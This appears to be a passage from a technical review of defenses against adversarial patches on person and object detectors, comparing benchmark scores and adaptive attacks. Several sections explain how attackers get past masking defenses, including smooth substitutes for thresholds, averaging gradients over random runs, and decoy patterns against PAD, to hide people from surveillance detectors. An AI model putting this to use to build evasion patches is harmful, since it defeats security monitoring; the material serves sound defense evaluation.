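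| NatPatch | 76.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 89.0 |
| AdvTexture | 73.9 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The AdvTexture row provides little evidence about clothing. Ma and colleagues pasted the texture on as a patch only slightly larger than the others, and the undefended detectors still found most people, unlike the undefended detector in the clothing simulations for ASD.

DisPatch slightly raised the score on clean photographs. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion model and the detectors both being trained on COCO, since repainting makes a picture more like COCO. An operator whose detector was trained on other images would need a diffusion model trained on those images. Average recall, which also counts detections under stricter IoU thresholds, fell from 71.8 to 70.5 on clean photographs, so some boxes probably became less exact.

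Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks on 873 APRICOT photographs. Without a defense, attacks that could produce any false object succeeded on 42.4% of them. DisPatch and NutNet reduced this to nearly the same rate, 24.8% and 25.0% respectively.

DisPatch was also tested on 600 selected video frames of a person wearing a printed patch about 30 cm square. Depending on the lighting, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 80% to 100% of frames without a defense, 17% to 26% with DisPatch, and 23% to 27% with NutNet. The patch counted as successful unless the detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9, which is a strict rule because many surveillance systems would accept a much less confident detection.

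DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, before the detector runs. That is too slow for driving, and Ma and colleagues recommend DisPatch for recorded video. Using ten times as many denoising steps increased the time to 3.16 seconds and left the scores almost unchanged.

### An adaptive attack that weakened itself

To evade DisPatch, Ma and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards a patch δ for staying the same when the diffusion model turns it into δ̃:

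$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{attack}+\alpha\cdot\text{mean}\,\lVert\delta-\tilde\delta\rVert_2$$

The patch lowered undefended YOLOv3's score to 49.8 with α at 0, but the detector scored 76.1 with α at 0.5 and 85.7 with α at 5. DisPatch kept the score between 90.3 and 90.8 throughout. During optimization, the two terms nearly always conflicted and had not converged after 5,000 steps.

These results show that a patch has difficulty surviving regeneration unchanged, but it could change into another pattern that still fools the detector. To search for such a patch, an attacker would compute gradients through the diffusion model and the detector together, and score the repaired picture. Ma and colleagues didn't report such a test, or results for any α between 0 and 0.5, where more of the attack's strength would remain. Their evidence for robustness against informed attackers is therefore limited,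 even apart from the open question of how much the model's randomness helps.

### Removing a random style

Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, in *AntiStyler*, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, also compare a picture with an altered copy, but they make the copy without a generative model. They adapt style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of, say, a Van Gogh. It describes style by a Gram matrix, which records how strongly pairs of feature maps respond together:

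$$G_{kl}=\sum_i F_{ki}F_{li}$$

Here F<sub>ki</sub> is the response of feature map k at position i. Because the sum runs over all positions, moving a texture doesn't change the sum. Yankelev and colleagues found that adversarial regions and random noise both produce larger Gram matrices than ordinary regions.

Style transfer normally minimizes a content loss, which keeps objects in place, plus a style loss, which measures the distance from the chosen style. AntiStyler uses random noise as the style and reverses the sign of the second term:

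$$\mathcal L=\alpha\mathcal L_{content}-\beta\mathcal L_{style}$$

AntiStyler minimizes a loss to move the picture away from the noise. The pixels that change most form a raw mask. A series of filters joins neighbouring pixels in this mask, removes isolated ones and smooths the result. AntiStyler then masks the remaining pixels in the original picture.

According to Papernotes' *AntiStyler*, a secondhand summary, the defense also adds a border of random pixels before altering the picture. In a clean picture the border changes most, so fewer ordinary pixels reach the threshold. Without the border, Faster R-CNN's score on one set of clean images reportedly fell from 51.6 to 38.8.

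### How AntiStyler performed

*AntiStyler* tests its defense on COCO against three attacks on Faster R-CNN and DETR. The defense raised Faster R-CNN's average precision by 15 to 16 points, for example from 16.6 to 32.5, and DETR's by 9 to 11 points. These gains recovered between 42% and 67% of the precision lost to the patches. The defense had the highest score on attacked images in four of the six combinations of attack and detector. A full run with Faster R-CNN took about 93 milliseconds, compared with 43 for the detector alone, 45 with NutNet and 7,606 with DIFFender.

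The Inria tests cover seven detectors and nine patches. Averaging the published results by type of patch shows where the method works.

| Type of patch | Combinations tested | Average change in AP | Combinations in which AP fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, made to transfer between detectors | 14 | +46 | 1 |
| Printable | 21 | +24 | 0 |
| Natural-looking | 28 | +7 | 6 |

This ranking fits the premise that patches have a random texture. YOLO11, the newest detector in the group, gained little from the defense. Its score fell with three of the four natural-looking patches and rose by only 0.2 with the fourth. The clean and attacked tests may have used different labels, because the SSD detector scored 79.4 under one T-SEA patch with the defense but only 57.7 on clean images without it.

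The defense in *AntiStyler* reduces performance on clean images, although the paper claims it doesn't. The largest loss on COCO was only half a point, but on Inria, YOLO4 lost 3.2 points and YOLO11 lost 3.0. Clean performance also fell on Superstore, a set of real-world photographs with printed patches. False masks mostly covered vegetation and vivid fabrics.

The paper also calls the defense "fully agnostic", meaning that it needs no information about the attack. The defense needs no training, but its designers used validation images to choose different filter settings for each dataset. For Inria, those images carried three of the nine patches that appear in the results. An operator facing unknown patches couldn't tune the defense this way.

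Yankelev and colleagues designed adaptive attacks at three levels of knowledge. The first only makes the patch smoother, the second computes gradients through the style-removal step, and the third applies the whole defense during optimization. Papernotes reports that the defense still raised scores by about 5 to 7 points, and that the hard thresholds hampered the third attack. Attackers can often get around such thresholds, so the result may overstate the defense's resistance.

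### What to put in the hole

| Fill | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | PAD | The black shape can itself look like an object |
| Grey | NutNet | The same risk, and lower scores than black in the APDE tests |
| Blur | ASD | Broad shapes and colours remain |
| Inpainting from outside the mask | Jedi, DIFFender | The new content is a guess, and diffusion models are slow |
| Regeneration | DisPatch | Parts of the patch can influence their own replacement |

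Zheng and colleagues combined nine defenses with black, grey and inpainted fills. Black gave better results than grey, while inpainting helped only some defenses. These differences were small compared with those between the defenses, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that slow, exact restoration is unnecessary.

That conclusion holds better for hiding attacks than for appearing attacks. In two of Ma and colleagues' examples, PAD covered the patch correctly, but the detector reported the black area as an object. PAD reduced the success rate of APRICOT attacks aimed at a particular class from 8.2% to 1.7%, but when any false object counted as a success, the rate fell only from 42.4% to 33.8%. Zheng and colleagues would have missed this problem because their test of appearing attacks counted only false detections of people. PAD scored a perfect 0.0 on that test for all six detectors.

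### Objects that vanish or appear

A diffusion model paints what is plausible given the surrounding picture, which may differ from what was there. If a cell covers a whole small object, the surrounding picture contains no trace of it, and the model may fill the space with background. Ma and colleagues chose a grid of 32 × 32 cells partly for this reason. With a 16 × 16 grid, which has larger cells, repainting visibly damaged a person's head and feet, and a snowboard. With a 64 × 64 grid, each cell had too little context, and YOLOv3's score on clean photographs fell from 93.4 to 87.5.

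A model trained on pictures full of people could also make the opposite error and paint a person into an ambiguous shape. This would affect average precision only if the detector drew a box there. DisPatch's scores on clean images suggest that such errors were rare or harmless on Inria, but those tests measured only person detection, so they provide little evidence about other objects, such as a distant car or a bag on a platform.

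These errors matter more when a person looks at the image afterwards. Viewers can tell that a black or grey square hides information, but they may mistake a repainted shirt for the original. Ma and colleagues suggest applying DisPatch to recorded footage when investigators are trying to locate a suspect. The model might have invented a logo, a face or an object in someone's hand, and it may have removed the patch, which is itself evidence of an attack. An operator can limit this danger by using the repaired image only to compute the detection boxes, then displaying them on the original frame with the mask outlined.

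## How the defenses compare on one benchmark, and against informed attackers

Researchers usually test a new defense on their own choice of patches, photographs and detectors, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Results can conflict even for the same defense. Hayes reported that digital watermarking lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean pictures by 12%, but Naseer and colleagues measured a loss of 22.8%.

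The Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE), which Zheng and colleagues presented at a computer-vision conference in October 2025, tests nine detection-based defenses, two certified defenses and eleven detectors under the same conditions. For the hiding attacks, they pasted a patch onto every person in 1,000 photographs chosen from Inria and COCO. They optimized the patches against the detectors alone, so the main comparison measures how well the defenses work against an attacker who doesn't know about them.

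### Scores on pasted patches

The table gives AP for detecting people. The means cover all eleven detectors, and the last column gives each defense's worst result for any single combination of attack and detector.

| Defense | Clean photographs | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
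| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Z-Mask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are within 0.6 points of one another, which is too close to rank. NAPGuard had the highest mean on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. Their lowest scores differ more, and matter more in practice because an attacker can try several patches and wear the one that works. NutNet's lowest score is almost 9 points above the next best.

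Even these minimum scores probably overstate worst-case performance. Zheng and colleagues used thirteen attack methods, but the main comparison appears to include only the eight they ran against every detector. SAC scored 4.17 against AdvCloak, though its lowest score in the table is 20.62, and Ad-YOLO scored 8.19 against AdvTshirt, though its lowest score in the table is 26.59.

LGS, the oldest of the nine defenses, scored a surprisingly good 71.58, but Zheng and colleagues tested a modified version. LGS normally darkens suspicious pixels in proportion to their gradient, which they considered too weak against patches that attackers had optimized to be smooth. They replaced the darkening with the same filling they used for the other defenses. The score therefore shows that pixel gradients are still useful for locating these patches, but not that the original LGS would do this well.

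The benefit of a defense also depends on the detector. YOLOv7 was the most robust, scoring 65.14 on attacked photographs with no defense. NutNet lowered that score to 63.66 and DIFFender to 56.53, while NAPGuard raised it to 77.74. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, was the weakest, scoring 4.56 with no defense. NutNet and PAD each raised its score to almost 67. An operator with a detector that already resists most patches could lose more from a defense's false masks than the defense recovers. The *AntiStyler* tests, in which YOLO11 gained little, are consistent with this.

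A smaller test compared five patches of different shapes, but each came from a different attack method, so the test can't separate the effect of shape from the strength of the attack. NAPGuard scored 78.54 against a square patch and between 74.09 and 77.36 against circular, dog-shaped and cartoon-shaped ones. Its lowest score was 52.21 against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch that was also the hardest of the five for every other defense. These scores give little support to Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that NAPGuard does worse against irregular shapes because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches.

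### What a defense costs when nobody is attacking

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard left scores on clean photographs almost unchanged. All three are networks trained to recognize patches, and they seldom mark anything in a photograph without one. NAPGuard had an advantage because it was trained on patches pasted into photographs from Inria and COCO, which also supplied the test photographs. DIFFender lowered clean scores the most, reducing Deformable DETR's from 92.23 to 76.31.

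Most cameras see few attacks, so small losses on clean photographs can outweigh large gains on attacked ones. NutNet gains about 46 points on attacked photographs and loses about 3.3 on clean ones. If scores simply averaged over a mixture of the two, NutNet's gains and losses would cancel when roughly 7% of photographs contained a patch. The figure is about 3% for PAD, 13% for LGS and well under 0.1% for NAPGuard. AP doesn't average exactly this way, and a guard may care much more about missing one disguised intruder than about missing several passers-by. But by this calculation NAPGuard is clearly better than NutNet in ordinary use, although they score nearly the same under attack. An operator could also reduce the loss on clean photographs by merging the boxes from the masked and original images, as ASD does.

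Zheng and colleagues found that SAC was the fastest defense and NutNet was among the fastest. PAD takes half a minute per image, which is too slow for live video, however accurate it is.

Defenses can also create false detections under an appearing attack. Zheng and colleagues made a patch that YOLOv2 mistakes for a person and tried it on six detectors. NutNet and PAD eliminated every false person. Zheng and colleagues write that only Ad-YOLO increased false detections, but their results show that other defenses did too. On the SSD detector, the score for false people rose from 2.99 with no defense to 7.01 with SAC, 12.01 with Z-Mask and 12.58 with DIFFender.

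### Accurate masks and restored detections

NAPGuard located the patches much more accurately than any other defense, while NutNet had the lowest attack success rate but located them with only average accuracy. The next table compares mask accuracy with AP for two of the attacks. Mask accuracy is the IoU of the mask and the true patch, as a percentage, computed over the pooled pixels of all the images.

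| Defense | AdvPatch: mask IoU | AdvPatch: AP | AdvTexture: mask IoU | AdvTexture: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.89 | – | 44.41 |
| NAPGuard | 65.18 | 74.36 | 49.23 | 68.20 |
| NutNet | 20.80 | 72.32 | 43.79 | 80.16 |
| PAD | 21.35 | 68.36 | 21.38 | 72.78 |
| SAC | 20.92 | 52.37 | 31.84 | 58.75 |
| Ad-YOLO | 17.85 | 57.34 | 35.90 | 64.32 |
| DIFFender | 8.34 | 51.59 | 11.87 | 59.98 |

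Against AdvPatch, NutNet and SAC have nearly the same mask accuracy, measured by IoU, but detection is 20 points better with NutNet. IoU doesn't reflect this difference because it falls whether a mask is too small or too large. For a patch of 10,000 pixels, a mask that covers 2,100 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 0.21 and leaves most of the patch working. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 37,600 pixels of pavement has the same IoU, but it removes the attack and covers nothing the detector needs. Zheng and colleagues describe SAC's masks as small and mostly inside the patch, and NutNet's as spreading into the background.

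NAPGuard draws boxes, which fit square patches closely and give it high IoU scores. But if it fails to recognize a patch, it usually leaves the whole patch in place. NutNet judges each small block separately, so it can miss some blocks and still remove enough of the patch for the detector to find the person again. This may be why NutNet did better against AdvTexture, although Zheng and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

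The defenses located larger patches more easily, but person detection after masking was worse. A large patch leaves less of the person visible even when the mask fits it perfectly.

Zheng and colleagues suggest identifying defenses that mask too much background by comparing the pooled IoU, in which large patches count for more, with the per-image average. They expect a defense whose masks spread into the background to have a pooled IoU below its per-image average, as PAD does. This test is unreliable, because NutNet's pooled IoU is above its average, like SAC's, even though they also report that NutNet tends to mask background.

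Mask accuracy still matters when the mask is the final output. For example, NAPGuard is the better choice for a guard who receives an alarm with the patch outlined. An automatic system that acts on the detection boxes depends on their accuracy after masking, but Wu and colleagues mostly judged NAPGuard by how well it located patches.

### Certified defenses under the same attack

Zheng and colleagues also tested two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, limiting the number and size of patches to suit them. Against one T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, DetectorGuard scored 68.50 and ObjectSeeker 69.16. NutNet, NAPGuard and PAD all scored between 86 and 88, while SAC and Jedi scored lower than both certified defenses. A second patch lowered ObjectSeeker's score by only 0.25 points, compared with 3.4 for NutNet and 6.3 for PAD. They didn't test the certified defenses with three patches.

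These figures measure the defenses against one attack that wasn't designed to evade them, and they don't include ObjectSeeker's certified recall. An attacker who studies NutNet may be able to push its score far below 87, but no patch within the stated limits can hide a person whom ObjectSeeker has certified. ObjectSeeker's guarantee therefore comes with a score 18 points lower than NutNet's under an easy attack, though that gap could shrink or reverse under a harder one.

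### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also tested the defenses on 540 phone photographs of their 30 printed patches, or 18 per patch. They took the photographs from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. Distance and light alone make 15 combinations, so no patch can have been photographed in many of the possible combinations of distance, light and angle.

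The defenses did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where it is most visible and the attack is strongest. AP was 30 to 50% lower there than at other angles. An average over all angles therefore includes many frames in which the patch posed little threat. Detection with the defenses also improved in brighter light.

LGS and NAPGuard removed printed patches effectively, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that defenses that do well in digital tests generally do well in physical ones. PAD was the exception. It found the printed patches but also tended to mistake the people for patches and mask them, and many defenses with lower digital scores did better in the physical tests.

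PAD's design may explain this. Its compression cue is weaker on printed patches than on pasted ones, and PAD blacks out whole regions, so a less precise heat map can remove an entire person from the image. Its digital score of 76.12 is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform with a real camera.

None of these printed patches came from an attacker who knew about the defenses.

### Attacking through the defense

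In their 2020 paper on certified defenses, Chiang and colleagues tested LGS and digital watermarking against an attacker who knew the defense. They first repeated the original tests with an ordinary attack and got similar results. Then they included the defense when optimizing the patch. With a 42-by-42-pixel patch, the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 14% with LGS and from 56% to 13% with watermarking. With a 60-by-60-pixel patch, accuracy was 3% with LGS and 5% with watermarking. The attacker could place the patch only in a corner of the image, which should have made the attack harder.

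To include a defense, the attacker needs to know how a small change to the patch affects the network's output after the defense has altered the picture. If d is the defense and L the attacker's loss on the altered picture, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L(d(x))}{\partial x}=\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{x}},\qquad \hat{x}=d(x)$$

A white-box attacker can compute the second factor, the network's own gradient. The difficulty is the first factor, the derivative of the defense d. Suppose d rounds brightness to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.62 and 0.63 both become 0.6, so the derivative is zero and the optimizer gets no direction, even if the detector would miss the person at 0.7.

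Athalye, Carlini and Wagner get around this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). *advertorch v0.1* (2019), which describes a software toolkit for such attacks, explains that the attacker runs the real defense when computing the output but substitutes the derivative of another function when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The optimizer then raises the pixel in small steps. The rounded value doesn't change until the pixel passes 0.65, when it rounds to 0.7 and the attack succeeds.

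The identity is a good substitute when a defense changes the picture only slightly. Masking changes it drastically. For a single pixel with brightness x and mask value M, the defended pixel is x(1 − M), and its derivative is

$$(1-M)-x\frac{\partial M}{\partial x}$$

When M is 1, the first term is zero. With a hard threshold, the second is zero as well. Using the identity replaces the whole expression with 1, which tells the optimizer how to fool the detector if the pixel gets through but not how to get it through. An attacker can supply that information by replacing the threshold θ with a smooth curve when computing the gradient:

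$$M\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\theta)/T}}$$

Here s is the suspicion score, and T sets how gradual the curve is. If s is 0.6, θ is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the curve has a slope of about 2. Lowering the suspicion score by 0.01 therefore lowers the mask value by about 0.02, and the optimizer can follow this slope towards a pattern that the mask misses.

The choice of substitute can determine whether a defense appears to work. Chiang and colleagues broke watermarking by using the identity as the substitute. For LGS, they computed gradients through the smoothing formula itself, which provided enough information even though the thresholding around it has no usable gradient. Naseer and colleagues had used the identity against LGS, and their attack mostly failed. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) retested both defenses with BPDA on another classifier. Accuracy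 collapsed with watermarking but fell by only about seven points with LGS.

The LGS formula, x ⊙ (1 − λg), suggests why. The identity leaves out how the gradient map g depends on the patch, so the gradient used by the optimizer doesn't reflect that a smoother patch would keep more of its brightness. The tests also used different classifiers and patches, but a reader of only the two milder results would have trusted a defense that a better-designed attack reduces to 3%.

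### Defenses that only make the gradient hard to compute

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses that make standard gradient-based attacks fail without removing the patterns that would fool the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which this happens:

- **Shattered gradients** come from steps with no derivative or a misleading one, such as rounding or a hard threshold.
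- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defense, which makes the computed direction change from one run to the next.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients** come from very long computations, for example when a defense feeds a network's output back into it many times.

An attacker can use BPDA against shattered gradients and can overcome randomness in a defense by averaging the gradient over many runs. Suppose the true average gradient for a pixel is 0.1, but single runs scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. A single run then gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. The average of 100 runs is correct 84% of the time, and the average of 500 runs almost 99%. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), which proposes a defense for image classifiers, averaged over 500 samples to attack its own method.

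Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, and circumvented six completely and one partially. Carlini and Wagner had earlier evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

Researchers responded by attacking their own defenses before publication, but that often failed to reveal the weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that testers can't automate adaptive attacks and have to tailor them to each defense.

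Most of this history concerns image classifiers and faint changes spread over a whole picture, but the results for LGS and watermarking show that patch defenses can fail in the same way. Patch defenses could still in principle be harder to break, because an attacker with a printed patch can change fewer pixels and has to make one pattern work in many photographs.

### How APDE attacked the defenses

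Zheng and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against each of the nine detection-based defenses.

| Defense | How they attacked it | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Its designers' own adaptive attack | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Its designers' own adaptive attack | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Its designers' own adaptive attack | Less affected than NutNet |
| Z-Mask, Jedi | Their designers' own adaptive attacks | Relatively robust |
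| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | Added the defense's output to the patch's loss | Vulnerable |
| LGS | Rewarded smoothness in the patch | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | Made the patch resemble its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

They conclude that a defense is relatively robust if it uses a complex model (as PAD does) or a random one (DIFFender), or if it looks for properties that all patches share (Z-Mask and Jedi).

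The failed attacks are much weaker evidence than the successful ones. For five of the nine defenses, Zheng and colleagues reused the designers' own attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that designers' attacks are often inadequate. The same attack can also support opposite conclusions in different tests. SAC lost only one point to its designers' attack, but Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed it using other patches and photographs.

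Complexity and randomness are also two well-known causes of obfuscated gradients. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its use of the Segment Anything Model, through which they say an attacker can't trace gradients. But that model is a neural network, so it has gradients. The obstacles are more likely the non-differentiable steps around it, such as the percentile threshold and the rule for choosing regions, which an attacker can try to replace with smooth approximations.

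An attacker may be able to ignore the segmentation model and just keep the patch's heat-map scores low, because PAD masks a region only if the heat map already covers more than half of it. Since PAD always selects the highest-scoring fifth of pixels, an attacker could also try placing a more conspicuous pattern elsewhere to take up that fifth. Zheng and colleagues tried neither approach. They tested one indirect attack, which constrained the patch to match its surroundings in content and image quality. It failed, but the constraint may have weakened the patch against the detector, as happened with the adaptive attack on DisPatch.

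Attacking DIFFender takes a lot of computation because the defense is randomized and its diffusion model runs the same network repeatedly. One full run of DIFFender with a detector took 7.6 seconds in the *AntiStyler* tests, so 500 runs for a single optimization step would take about an hour. An attacker could probably use far fewer runs, because optimizing a patch already means averaging over many photographs, and each photograph can have its own random draw without adding computation. The attacker also has to optimize the patch only once, before printing it.

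As with the randomly placed canaries, the protection depends on how many of the random outcomes a single patch can beat, and an attack that stalls on noisy gradients doesn't measure that number.

The argument for Z-Mask and Jedi is better because it doesn't depend on the optimizer's difficulties. If a patch needs high entropy or extreme internal responses to work, an attacker who suppresses them weakens the patch. The entropy-limited patches in the Jedi tests were much weaker. But both defenses were among the weakest in the main comparison, with means below 60, so an adaptive attack had less room to lower their scores. A defense that falls from 76 to 60 is still more useful than one that stays at 57. The argument also may not apply to large patterns, which may need neither property.

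When an attack fails, testers can check in several ways whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. They can enlarge the patch until it covers the whole person. The attack should then succeed against any defense, and if it doesn't, the problem is in the optimizer. They can also try a search that uses no gradients, such as the local search in the advertorch toolkit. If it finds better patches than the gradient attack did, the gradients were misleading. Finally, they can optimize a patch against a simplified copy of the defense, with smooth thresholds and no randomness, and then test it on the real one.

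Adversarial training avoids much of this uncertainty, because the detector has no separate masking step and an attacker can compute its gradients directly. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the resistance it gives to one kind of attack doesn't carry over to others. *PBCAT* (2025) tries to overcome this by training detectors on both small patches and faint whole-image changes, so that they also resist large adversarial textures they have never seen.

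## Patches designed to look natural

Ma and colleagues point out that early patches against person detectors were easy for people to notice. Attackers have since developed naturalistic patches, such as a picture of a dog or a car on a T-shirt that hides the wearer from a detector. An optimizer free to set every pixel tends to produce a garish pattern, so the attacker has to restrict its output. This restriction also removes some of the cues that defenses use.

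### How attackers restrict a patch

Some attackers make patches look natural by searching only among pictures that a generative model can produce. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, learns from photographs how to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the attacker adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. Hu, Kung and colleagues introduced a GAN-based attack in 2021, which appears as GNAP in benchmarks and as NatPatch in the ASD paper. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduced DM-NAP, which uses a diffusion model guided by a text description of the subject. Without the description during optimization, the patch lost its natural look but was about as strong an attack.

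A patch that looks like a dog has smooth areas and ordinary colours, which should make it harder to detect by steep gradients, as LGS does, or by high entropy, as Jedi does. It also looks unlike the noisy squares in SAC's training set, and an autoencoder trained on photographs may reconstruct it too accurately to flag it. But the patch still has a border and is unrelated to the street behind it, so PAD's comparison with the surroundings should be less affected.

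Other attackers start from what is already in the image and limit how visibly they change it. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) takes this approach with an "Invisible Adversarial Patch" against image classifiers. People notice a change in a clear sky more easily than the same change in gravel, so the method favours busy textures and keeps each pixel's base colour. The patch closely resembles the area it replaces, which weakens the contrast and mismatch cues. The method also weakens saliency cues. Across four networks, the peak of the Grad-CAM heat map lay outside the patch in about 70% of attacked pictures.

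AdvCaT's four-colour palette is a third kind of restriction, and designers of vehicle patterns have tried similar limits.

### Escaping people and escaping software

Wu and colleagues describe naturalness as a way to evade human eyes. How well a patch evades people is poor evidence of how well it evades an automated patch detector, and vice versa. Even for human viewers, "natural" can mean that a patch is plainly visible but gives no reason for suspicion, like a picture of a dog on a T-shirt, or that it is meant to go unseen.

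Dutta and Zhang tested visibility with 28 people who had a background in machine learning. Each participant compared 20 pairs of clean and attacked pictures and could also answer that both looked clean or both looked attacked. Half the pairs used IAP, and half used MPGD, a rival method that limits how far each pixel can change. Participants picked out the attacked picture in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the MPGD pairs. Yet MPGD patches got past three automated defenses, Jujutsu, DIFFender and DiffPAD, more than 92% of the time.

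Software can still find patches designed to look natural to people. Wu and colleagues report that NAPGuard, their network for finding patches, located two such kinds, GNAP and DM-NAP, with average precisions of 88.27 and 98.66 respectively. *Diffusion to Confusion* reports a survey in which people chose between its patches and GNAP's. The survey compares how the two look in pictures, but it doesn't show whether a guard would notice either of them on a coat, or whether software would find them.

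### GNAP and DM-NAP in the APDE benchmark

Zheng and colleagues tested six defenses against both attacks. The table gives AP for detecting people and mask IoU as a percentage, and includes the conspicuous AdvPatch for comparison.

| Defense | GNAP: AP | GNAP: mask IoU | DM-NAP: AP | DM-NAP: mask IoU | AdvPatch: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.48 | – | 71.23 | – | 33.89 |
| SAC | 73.47 | 0.07 | 71.42 | 1.32 | 52.37 |
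| Ad-YOLO | 75.48 | 4.61 | 72.16 | 1.84 | 57.34 |
| DIFFender | 67.51 | 13.80 | 72.08 | 7.74 | 51.59 |
| NAPGuard | 81.26 | 10.59 | 74.01 | 35.01 | 74.36 |
| NutNet | 80.50 | 38.86 | 81.32 | 13.04 | 72.32 |
| PAD | 83.15 | 25.45 | 84.59 | 18.60 | 68.36 |

SAC masked very little of the natural patches, and AP barely changed. Ad-YOLO did little better. DIFFender made detection worse against GNAP, which suggests that its false masks hurt detection more than removing the patches helped. Zheng and colleagues conclude that natural patches evade defenses better than conspicuous ones.

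But the first row of the table shows that the natural patches also did much less harm. With no defense, the detectors scored 73.48 and 71.23 against them, compared with 33.89 against AdvPatch. A defense that adds 10 points to a score of 73 may therefore repair a larger share of the damage than one that adds 20 points to a score of 34.

The benchmark's mean AP on clean photographs was 92.70. GNAP lowered it by about 19 points, DM-NAP by about 21 and AdvPatch by about 59. PAD recovered roughly half of the loss from GNAP, 62% of the loss from DM-NAP and 59% of the loss from AdvPatch, so it countered the natural patches about as well as the conspicuous one. NutNet recovered 37% and 47% of the losses from the natural patches and 65% of the loss from AdvPatch. SAC recovered almost nothing from the natural patches and 31% from AdvPatch. These shares are approximate because the scores for individual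 attacks seem to cover a different mix of detectors or patches from the clean average.

An attacker who cared only about fooling the software would have done better with the garish AdvPatch in nearly every case. It still left a lower AP than either natural patch against five of the six defenses. Against the sixth, NAPGuard, AdvPatch and DM-NAP were almost level.

Natural-looking patches may do part of their damage by covering the body. PAD blacks out the regions it detects, so the person is still partly covered in the repaired image. Its gains of 10 and 13 points therefore suggest that the pattern itself caused at least that much of the damage. The comparison didn't include a plain picture of the same size as a control, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining damage was adversarial.

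### What naturalness costs the attacker

*Diffusion to Confusion*, which introduced DM-NAP, reported much stronger attacks than the benchmark did. The next table shows its results for patches optimized against YOLOv2, along with an unoptimized picture. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | AP on YOLOv2 | Mean AP on eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized picture | 62.74 | 66.6 |
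| DM-NAP | 8.56 | 46.2 |
| T-SEA | 7.52 | 21.5 |
| AdvPatch | 2.68 | 22.0 |

The natural patch, DM-NAP, was nearly as strong as the conspicuous ones on the detector it was made for. Looking natural weakened it mainly on other detectors, where it added less than half as much damage as the conspicuous patches did, beyond that of the unoptimized picture. The nine DM-NAP patches in the appendix, each made for a different detector, followed the same pattern. They lowered AP to about 20 on average on their own targets and to about 45 on other detectors. Results varied widely, though, and the patch made for YOLOv5 lowered that detector's AP only to 38.66.

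The benchmark's score of 71.23 for DM-NAP looks odd beside these figures. Zheng and colleagues also optimized their patches against the detectors they tested, yet these did less damage than the designers' unoptimized picture did on average. The two studies used different photographs, and perhaps different patch sizes, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest the benchmark's DM-NAP patches were weak examples. They did less damage than AdvPatch, but a better-made natural patch could do more.

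The SAC results in *Diffusion to Confusion* support the same conclusion. On YOLOv2, SAC raised AP against AdvPatch from 2.68 to 24.53, and against a GAN-based patch from 12.06 to 16.32. Against DM-NAP, a diffusion-based patch, AP was 11.62 both with and without SAC. The diffusion patch was therefore the most effective of the three against YOLOv2 with SAC, the opposite of the benchmark's result for SAC.

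Making the patch also involves a trade-off between naturalness and attack strength. Giving the diffusion model more freedom can produce attractive pictures that no longer fool the detector, while too little freedom lowers the picture's quality. The paper claims only "acceptable attack performance" compared with other methods. If both searches work perfectly, a search restricted to natural pictures can't find a stronger pattern than an unrestricted one, because the unrestricted search also includes every natural picture. How much the restriction weakens the attack depends on the detector and on how well the optimizer works.

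### Fine detail or unfamiliar training data

Researchers disagree about why natural-looking patches are hard to detect. Wu and colleagues think it is because the patches' fine detail, or high-frequency content, resembles their surroundings. They believe most of a patch's harmful features lie in this detail. When they compared the frequency content of clean images with that of images carrying AdvPatch or GNAP, the GNAP images were close to the clean ones at high frequencies.

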